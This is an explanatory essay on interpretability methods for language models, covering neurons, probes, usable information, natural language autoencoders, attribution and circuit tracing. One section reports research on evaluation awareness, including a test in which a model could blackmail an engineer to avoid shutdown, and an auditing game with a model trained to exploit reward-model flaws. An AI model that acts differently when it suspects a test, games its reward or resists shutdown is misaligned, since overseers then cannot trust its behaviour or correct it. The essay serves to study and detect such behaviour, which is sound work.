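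Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the model's computation rather than what makes them fire. Each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector, so it makes the same kind of contribution whatever caused it to fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

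### Why a neuron's meaning is still inferred

The John neuron's activation is observed, but "promotes John" is a hypothesis about it. The automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, yet the recorded activations would be the same under either description. Similarly, Arora and colleagues' "say a capital" neuron is automatically described as firing on the word "is" when it refers to state capitals. In each case both labels could be right, since one describes the neuron's effect and the other describes what makes it fire.

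A neuron's description also depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff between strong and weak activations. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that detects the *Titanic* but also activates more weakly on stories about other voyages and on technologies such as steam engines. If we include the weaker activations, the neuron seems to detect something much broader. His audit tool also listed some unrelated functions for this neuron, but in many of the texts behind those listings, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words.

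Cammarata writes, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". Another of his neurons fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses written in Base64. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them. This fits the access view well, since the neuron looked polysemantic only to someone who couldn't read Base64. But a neuron that seems to have one meaning may also have a second, which an observer missed because they hadn't seen the texts that would reveal it.

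Neurons do remove one source of doubt, because researchers only have to defend the label they give a neuron. With a dictionary feature, they also have to defend the direction, since a different sparsity penalty could have produced a different one. If researchers could explain a model using neurons alone, critics could still argue that the descriptions were products of the method, but not that the neurons were.

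### Whether neurons are natural units

Neurons might be convenient only because they are easy to record. A fixed mixture of neurons is just as easy to record, but that doesn't make it a natural unit. The main reason to treat neurons differently from such mixtures is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the vector (2, −1) into (2, 0). Along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same vector has coordinates 0.71 and 2.12. Both are positive, so applying the function to these coordinates leaves the vector unchanged. The network does only the first calculation. Researchers call the neurons a privileged basis because rotating the axes while keeping the same function changes the computation.

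Arora and colleagues' experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They also looked for circuits in the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. The coordinates of this output have no special status, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately. Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits of neurons to work as well. Another way to test whether neurons are special is to see whether random directions do as well under the same treatment, and Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study. If a random mixture of neurons were as easy to describe and simulate as a single neuron, successful descriptions of neurons would be no reason to prefer them.

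Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often rediscover neurons. Transcoders are trained to imitate an MLP with few active features, and those features don't have to match the MLP's neurons. Yet in the later layers of several models, features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for over half of all feature activations. This doesn't prove that neurons are the right units for every purpose, because transcoder features are built much like neurons, which may make copying neurons an easy solution. In early layers, few features matched neurons. Transcoders were also much better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the 1,500 phrases tested, the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for neurons.

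The case for neurons is weaker in the residual stream, the running vector to which every attention step and MLP adds its output. Many of the directions researchers study, including refusal directions, are in this stream. As with the final vectors earlier, we could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would give exactly the same replies. The rescaling step does not prevent this, because it depends on the vector's length, which rotation does not change, and the matrices can absorb any fixed weights on the coordinates. A single coordinate of the stream is as easy to record as a neuron, but we have no architectural reason to expect it to mean anything.

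Neurons can still help explain a score in the residual stream. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 and adds 3 × (0.5, 0.25) to the stream. Its contribution along the earlier refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8), is 3 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 1.5. If the total score is 2.0, the other 0.5 comes from other neurons, attention and the starting vector. We can also trace which neurons contributed to an activation, which is the kind of evidence realists needed to choose between two equally good codes. But attention has no such neurons, so a complete log of neurons still omits part of what enters the stream.

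Many behaviours also depend on groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, another study from Goodfire, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million prompts for groups of neurons that were repeatedly important together. Six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". When the researchers removed all six, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. The same was true of removing just one of the original six, because the others could make up for it. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

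Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues think the remaining prompts may involve computations that small groups don't perform, or groups that their method missed. The groups they find also depend on a setting that controls group size. They combined the results from six values of this setting because no single value suited every behaviour. They record each neuron's activation but infer where one group ends and another begins.

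The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a related worry, that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs, and we can't learn what the pairs do from a description of each neuron.

Single neurons may be good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activated them most, and the words they promoted, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

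## What a probe shows about a feature

If no single neuron tracks a property well, researchers can train a probe to combine many neurons, or many coordinates of the residual stream, into one score. They choose the property in advance and can check the score against labelled texts. Even if the score is nearly always right, this does not show that the probe measures the feature directly, so the feature may still be latent.

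### Training a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each property, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts, and label each one 1 if it has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the language model on every text and record the activation at one layer on the last token, when the model has read the whole text.
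3. Fit a weight for each coordinate, plus a constant, so that texts labelled 1 tend to get higher scores than texts labelled 0.
4. Score new texts that played no part in the fitting, and compare the scores with their labels.

The usual linear probe is logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability p that the text has the property:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. With weights (1.5, 0.5) and constant −2, the activation (2, 1) has a score of 3 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. Fitting adjusts the weights to minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label).

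Kantamneni and colleagues report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose the basketball probe has an AUC of 0.99 on new texts. This shows that a weighted sum of activations can distinguish basketball players from other athletes, at least in texts like those tested. The researchers recorded each athlete's sport in the labels, so the sport isn't latent. Whether the model represents the sport is latent, and nobody has a record of that to compare with the scores. The scores don't make it an observed variable under Borsboom's conditions, since even the relation between score and label has exceptions.

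### A property that only some probes can read

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first has activation 1 on French texts and 0 on English ones, and the second has activation 1 on questions and 0 on statements. All four kinds of text are equally common. We want to read from the layer whether a text is French or a question, but not both (the exclusive-or).

| Text | Activation (a, b) | Exclusive-or | Linear score, a + b | Two-layer score |
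|---|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English question | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| French question | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With the linear score, each text that has the property scores higher than the English statement and lower than the French question, so the AUC is 0.5. Other weights do no better. If both weights have the same sign, the two texts without the property rank first and last, and if the signs differ, the two texts with the property rank first and last. Half of the comparisons are wrong either way. A well-placed cut-off could still classify three of the four texts correctly, but the best logistic regression fit has both weights at zero and gives every text a probability of 0.5.

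A two-layer probe can compute c = a + b − 1, replacing negative results with zero, so that c is 1 only for the French question. The score a + b − 2c then equals the exclusive-or of a and b in every case, so the AUC is 1.

Both probes read the same activations from the same network, but the linear probe's failure suggests that the layer doesn't represent the exclusive-or, while the two-layer probe's success suggests that it does. The two-layer probe may have computed the exclusive-or itself by combining two attributes that the layer represents separately. But the network's next layer might also contain a neuron that computes c, like the third neuron of network B in the giraffe example. A linear probe on that next layer would then succeed, because c would be among the recorded activations.

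### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information measures how much information a layer contains about a feature, but it can't explain why only one of the probes in the example succeeds. The mutual information between two variables, I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the example, the activation fully determines the exclusive-or, so their mutual information is 1 bit whichever probe we train.

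It also gives the network no credit for its work. The data-processing inequality states that if a network computes an activation h from a text X, then for any property Y of the text

I(h; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A model's activations can't hold more information about a property than its input text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the vectors inside models such as BERT hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. In one experiment, it estimated that BERT's vectors held at most 12% more information than a control that gave each word the same vector in every context. It concludes that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

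Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They start with a family V of prediction rules, which are the rules available to some reader. Each rule f takes an activation X and gives a probability to each possible label, and f may also ignore the activation, written ∅. The remaining uncertainty is the best that any rule in the family can achieve:

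H_V(Y | X) = lowest possible average of −log₂ f[X](Y), over all f in V

The usable information is the amount by which seeing the activation lowers it:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Without the activation, the best rule for the exclusive-or gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the uncertainty is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If V contains only linear probes, the best rule still gives 0.5, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If V contains two-layer probes, some rule gives the right answer a probability as close to 1 as we like, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

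Xu and colleagues illustrate the definition with encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt a message, so in Shannon's sense the encrypted version contains as much information as the plain one. For a reader with ordinary language skills, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Similarly, a layer that computes c raises the information available to a linear probe from 0 bits to 1 without changing the mutual information. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't hold for usable information, which is a reason to probe activations even when the text is available.

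*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", which fits the access view. The idea also makes that view more precise, because we have to specify the family of rules instead of letting "access" cover everything a reader might need. But once we fix the family and the texts, the number of usable bits is a fact about the network, and every laboratory should get the same number, up to sampling error.

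One good reason to choose linear probes over other families is that each neuron in the next layer also starts with a weighted sum of its inputs. If a linear probe can read a property, one of those neurons could too, although perhaps none of them does. A linear probe's failure is weaker evidence, because a property it misses at one layer may still matter if the network computes it in one of its many later layers.

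### Separating the probe's work from the network's

More powerful probes can also memorise their training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

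| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one on real tags but could memorise almost everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. The control also affected a comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer may have made the word easier to identify, and a probe can guess most tags from the word alone.

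Accuracy on a control task's random tags depends partly on the network, because a probe can't memorise a tag for "cat" unless the activations distinguish "cat" from other words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a prompt-based probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the study. Other tests in the study suggested otherwise, and the paper questions whether accuracy on a control task can be credited to the probe alone.

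Recent studies design controls to rule out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The control probes could use position as well as the real ones could, but the real probes had a higher AUC in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

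*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an unusually clear result on one of its tasks, parity, which is whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Parity extends exclusive-or to longer inputs. The real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes, trained with labels shuffled between sequences, stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Comparing a probe's performance on real and random labels can't reveal every shortcut. A probe with the same fault as Klein's "service" scores could still do far better on the real labels, because opinions of the food help predict them.

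### Probes on changed data

Two probes with equally good test scores can give opposite answers on new kinds of text, just as the two giraffe detectors agreed on the proxy task but disagreed about the skyscraper.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) examines instruments whose readings come from a trained model. In its case study, which estimated temperature from sensor data, models with similar accuracy measured systematically different things, especially when the data changed. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all the models that the same training procedure could have produced agree in every setting where the quantity itself stays the same. For probes, this suggests training several on different samples and comparing their scores on new kinds of text. Disagreement would count against the label more strongly than agreement would support it, because all the probes could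 have picked up the same shortcut.

A probe built from a few dictionary features might be less likely to rely on something irrelevant, if each feature has a single meaning that people can read. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 properties. They passed each activation through a sparse autoencoder, kept the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose average strength differed most between the two labels, and fitted a logistic regression to those strengths.

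One study tested whether probes on dictionary features would help a researcher who already had five ordinary methods. For each property, the researcher picks the method that does best on validation data, and only then looks at the test results. With plenty of balanced data, a dictionary-feature probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 properties, but adding these probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC. They also gave no meaningful improvement when training data were scarce or unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the dictionary-feature probes.

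A feature's label can be accurate for the texts that suggested it but broader than what the feature tracks. For example, a dictionary feature labelled as concerning mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Other labels were wrong. One dictionary feature picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature separated ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the ChatGPT texts in the data ended in a full stop more often. They could have found the same problem with ordinary logistic regression, which was also most active on punctuation.

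The labels that define a probe's target can also be wrong. In a collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a vote among three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained several classifiers on the original labels. On the disputed sentences, a single dictionary feature that responds to ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. A probe that reproduces its labels also reproduces their errors, so the probe that is more accurate on those labels isn't always the better measure of the property.

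These results are evidence against using current dictionaries for probing, but they are weaker evidence about whether features are real. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage.

### Reading an activation as text

A probe scores a single property, and a list of active properties can leave out what matters most, such as how they combine. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the full sentence, we still wouldn't know whether the system holds it as a goal, a belief or a supposition.

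Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a reader that writes sentences. It has two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer takes an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector that should match the original activation.

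If h is the activation and z the text, training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. After training, the error was 20–40% of what it would have been if the reconstructor had always returned the average activation.

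Investigators don't have to specify which properties the verbalizer should look for, which is useful when they don't yet have a hypothesis. But the objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The reconstruction could be just as good if the two modules used a private code, for the same reason that remixing an autoencoder's code changes nothing. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This keeps the text readable, but its style and some of its biases come from another model's guesses.

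To check for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Unspoken awareness of tests

The method is best known for its use in studying evaluation awareness, which is when a model represents that it is being tested. Developers worry about this because a model might behave better in tests than in real use. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but the verbalizer produced the text "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

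To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the verbalizer describe the activation at each one. A grading model counted a transcript as aware if it judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this happened in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% for conversations with real users. In these tests, the model almost never said that it suspected it was being tested.

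These percentages measure how many transcripts had at least one of 50 descriptions flagged, not how strongly the model believes anything. Even rare grading errors therefore add up. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently each time, it would flag about 5% of transcripts in which the model had no suspicion (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

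Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the model's own belief as unobservable, so they tested whether their measure changed when the belief should. The measure was higher on tests than in real use. Steering the model towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic reduced the measure or left it the same in all eleven tests, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

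This is reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, but the verbalizer could also be inferring more than the activation encodes. It is a complete language model, so it is far more powerful than the two-layer probe in the exclusive-or example. If an activation encodes only that a prompt has an artificial plot, the verbalizer might infer that the prompt looks like a test. All three changes would affect that inference too. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely because the verbalizer receives one activation rather than the whole conversation.

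### Audits and invented details

The researchers also tested natural language autoencoders in an auditing game. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. It had learned about these flaws from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The auditor, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

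The result shows that the verbalizer helps an auditor, but it is less clear whether its output comes from the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the invented documents. When it mentioned the Oxford study, it might have decoded this from the activation, or the activation might have triggered information stored in its weights. An auditor who only wants to find the motive can use the answer in either case, but a researcher who wants to know what the activation represents needs to distinguish between them.

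Verbalizers also make things up. One explanation of a poem quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The researchers measured this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from explanations and check them against the text. Several patterns emerged:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the explanations of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
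- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to settle individual cases.

As reconstruction improved during training, the rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly the same. These checks also cover only claims about the input, which anyone can look up. To check claims about what the model suspects or plans, researchers need some other record. In one case, the training data provided it. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, and later found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. A successful prediction like this, about a separate record, is much better evidence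 than a plausible explanation.

### Words a model is poised to say

A study that Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced in July avoids both chosen labels and a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model goes on to produce. For layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

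J = average of (change in a final vector ÷ change in the activation at layer ℓ)

over 1,000 texts, including effects on later tokens. J is a matrix, and multiplying an activation by it gives an estimate of its usual contribution to the final vectors. The model's own output matrix then converts this estimate into a score for every token. Averaging over many texts brings out words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, whether or not it is about to say them.

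In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. The lens showed "orange" as the top word at several layers, although the sentence didn't mention fruit. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".

The lens can miss a property that the model uses. In another experiment, the model had to supply the next word of a passage where the grammar required an adjective. It correctly chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words. "Adjective" did appear there when researchers showed the model the same passage and asked for the part of speech. The model must have been sensitive to the grammar in both cases, so a word's absence from the lens is poor evidence that the property is absent from the activations. The basic lens also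 covers only concepts that a single token can name.

### What each reader makes available

A hook supplies the same recorded value to every method that reads it. The methods differ in what they compute from that value and in where the proposed meaning comes from.

| Reader | What it computes | Source of the proposed meaning | How the meaning can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | A label chosen by researchers | The sum tracks something that usually goes with the label |
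| Two-layer probe | A score after further computation | A label chosen by researchers | The probe, and not the network, combines the parts |
| Probe on dictionary features | A few strengths, then a weighted sum | The chosen label and automatic descriptions | The descriptions fit only some of the texts |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text | The verbalizer's own words | The verbalizer invents or infers something |
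| Jacobian lens | A score for every token | The model's vocabulary | The top words leave out a property in use |

Like the refusal score earlier, a score from a probe or lens is observed for anyone who has the tool and the activation. The verbalizer is slightly different because it samples its words at random, so the same activation can produce different explanations. Each explanation is still a record that people can read, but its description of the model remains an inference.

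None of these methods turns a latent feature into an observed one just by being accurate. Parity comes closest to being observed, because it has only two values, its definition is exact, and the probes were almost never wrong. Researchers can reliably label which of the model's replies are refusals, but a probe that predicts those labels perfectly might still be detecting harmfulness rather than refusal.

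## What attribution and intervention show about a feature

Even if a probe predicts refusals perfectly, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Researchers test whether it does with attribution and with interventions such as patching and steering, which provide evidence that a log of activations can't. But attribution assigns credit only among units the researcher has already chosen, and intervening on a direction can change the model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

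### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For the function F = 3x₁ + x₂, the gradients are 3 and 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives that input's contribution, so at (2, 1) the contributions are 6 and 1, which add up to the output of 7.

This works for linear functions but can fail for others. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the example

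f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient method assigns x an attribution of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of whatever we want to explain. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

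IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5 and the credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The function is flat from 1.5 to 2, so a baseline of 1.5 gives a credit of 0.

Both answers are correct. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, and the output at 2 differs from the output at 0 but not from the output at 1.5. Credits therefore explain the output only relative to a chosen baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image, on which a classifier's score should be close to zero. The absence of an internal activation is less obvious to define. A researcher could use zero, an average over many texts, or the activation from another prompt, and get different credits.

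Two reasonable attribution methods can give different results for the same function and baseline. One example is min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3), x₁ is smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley method changes one input at a time and averages over the possible orders. Whichever input changes last raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result over the other seems somewhat subjective.

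### Credit depends on the units

Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of two neurons, and their activations are (2, 1). With a baseline of zero, the first neuron gets 2 units of credit and the second gets 1. But we could also describe the activations by their scores along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The output is √2 times the first score and doesn't depend on the second, so the first direction gets all 3 units of credit.

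An overlapping set of directions gives a third answer. The vector (2, 1) also equals d₁ + √2 × d₃, where d₁ is (1, 0) and d₃ is (1, 1)/√2. The d₁ part adds 1 to the output and the d₃ part adds 2.

| Units | Credits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| d₁ and d₃ | 1 and 2 | 3 |

Every row is exact and equally complete. Attribution can establish how much each of the units we choose contributes, but it can't by itself show that the model's computation is organized into those units.

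Attributing an output to the words or pixels of the input avoids this choice, since those units are given, but it reveals little about the inside of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be the same for any two networks that give the same output on every input, because credit shouldn't depend on how someone implemented a function. This is sensible if we want to explain the function, but such attributions can't distinguish networks that compute the same function in different ways, so they can't show which internal features a network uses.

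### Maps that ignore the model, and credits that mislead

Attribution methods became popular partly through saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. In one test they replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another they trained a classifier on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what the original classifier learned should change in both cases.

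Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the network, produced almost the same maps after the weights were randomized. Its maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a classifier.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still showed a recognisable bird, although the signs of the credits no longer matched those in the original map. This is partly because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets zero credit whatever the weights are, so the bird's outline can remain in the map even if the network no longer recognises birds.

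*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of the weight test depend on the data, so a method that fails on one set of images may pass on another. In modified tests, each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for trained models and gave visibly different maps for random ones, so it passed, as did plain gradients.

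A map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about what the model would do. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.

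The problem appears even with a single input. All three functions below are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires x to receive the same credit in each.

| Function | Credit from baseline 0 | Gradient at x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 0 | None |
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| 2x − 3 × max(0, x − 1) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

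Someone who knows only that the credit is 1 must answer the same way for all three functions. If they guess "rises" with probability p and "falls" otherwise, they are right about the second function with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p. Raising one probability lowers the other, just as it would for someone who ignored the credit. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, users of complete and linear attribution methods can't in general do better than random guessing about how a model responds to such changes.

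This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on a particular trained network, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets. They advise stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many changed inputs. In the table, the plain gradient correctly shows the effect of small changes but doesn't help explain why the output was 1 instead of 0, so we can't conclude that either method is better overall.

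A related problem arises when inputs nearly always go together. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the training data, and training could produce either of two equally accurate models, one that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, if it ranks them at all. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so a ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this argument to show that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases, where "complete" means that it ranks every pair, not that credits add up. A ranking that is faithful to one network may therefore not be faithful to another trained by the same procedure.

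### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use attribution to follow a language model's computation from the prompt to the reply. They trace it through features learned by a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders described earlier, it imitates the model's MLPs, but each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose computation runs through these features.

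The replacement model makes mistakes that the original doesn't, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt they study. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the scale factors used in normalisation. They keep both fixed. Then, at every layer and position, they add an error term:

error = original MLP output − transcoder's output

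For example, if the original output along some direction is 5 and the active features contribute 3 and 1, the error is the remaining 1. With the errors added, the adjusted replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

Fixing the attention patterns and scale factors also makes the remaining steps between features linear. If feature s has activation 2 and a fixed weight of 1.5 connects it to feature t, then s contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the input of t. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the words of the prompt, through features, to the model's possible next words. Errors have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, because the graph doesn't explain where they came from. The full graph is too large for a person to read, so the researchers remove the parts that contribute least.

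The exact match in output is not evidence that the graph is right. If the transcoder had learned nothing and always returned 0, the error in the example would be 5 and the match would still be exact. We need to know how much of the output passes through features and how much through errors. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word over another, because the researchers used recorded attention patterns.

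A transcoder could closely match an MLP's outputs but compute them by different steps, so researchers test the graph by intervening in the original network. In the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might show "Dallas" contributing to features for Texas, and these contributing to the answer "Austin". If so, suppressing the Texas features in the original network should weaken "Austin", and putting in features for California should favour "Sacramento". When Anthropic's researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model switched to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone that the model uses the step from state to capital, because the original network could have responded differently.

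Barez and colleagues note that this research resembles work from the 1990s in which researchers extracted finite-state machines (simple step-by-step programs) from recurrent networks. In both cases, researchers build a simpler system to stand in for the network, so they must show that the network works the same way.

### Three rungs of causal evidence

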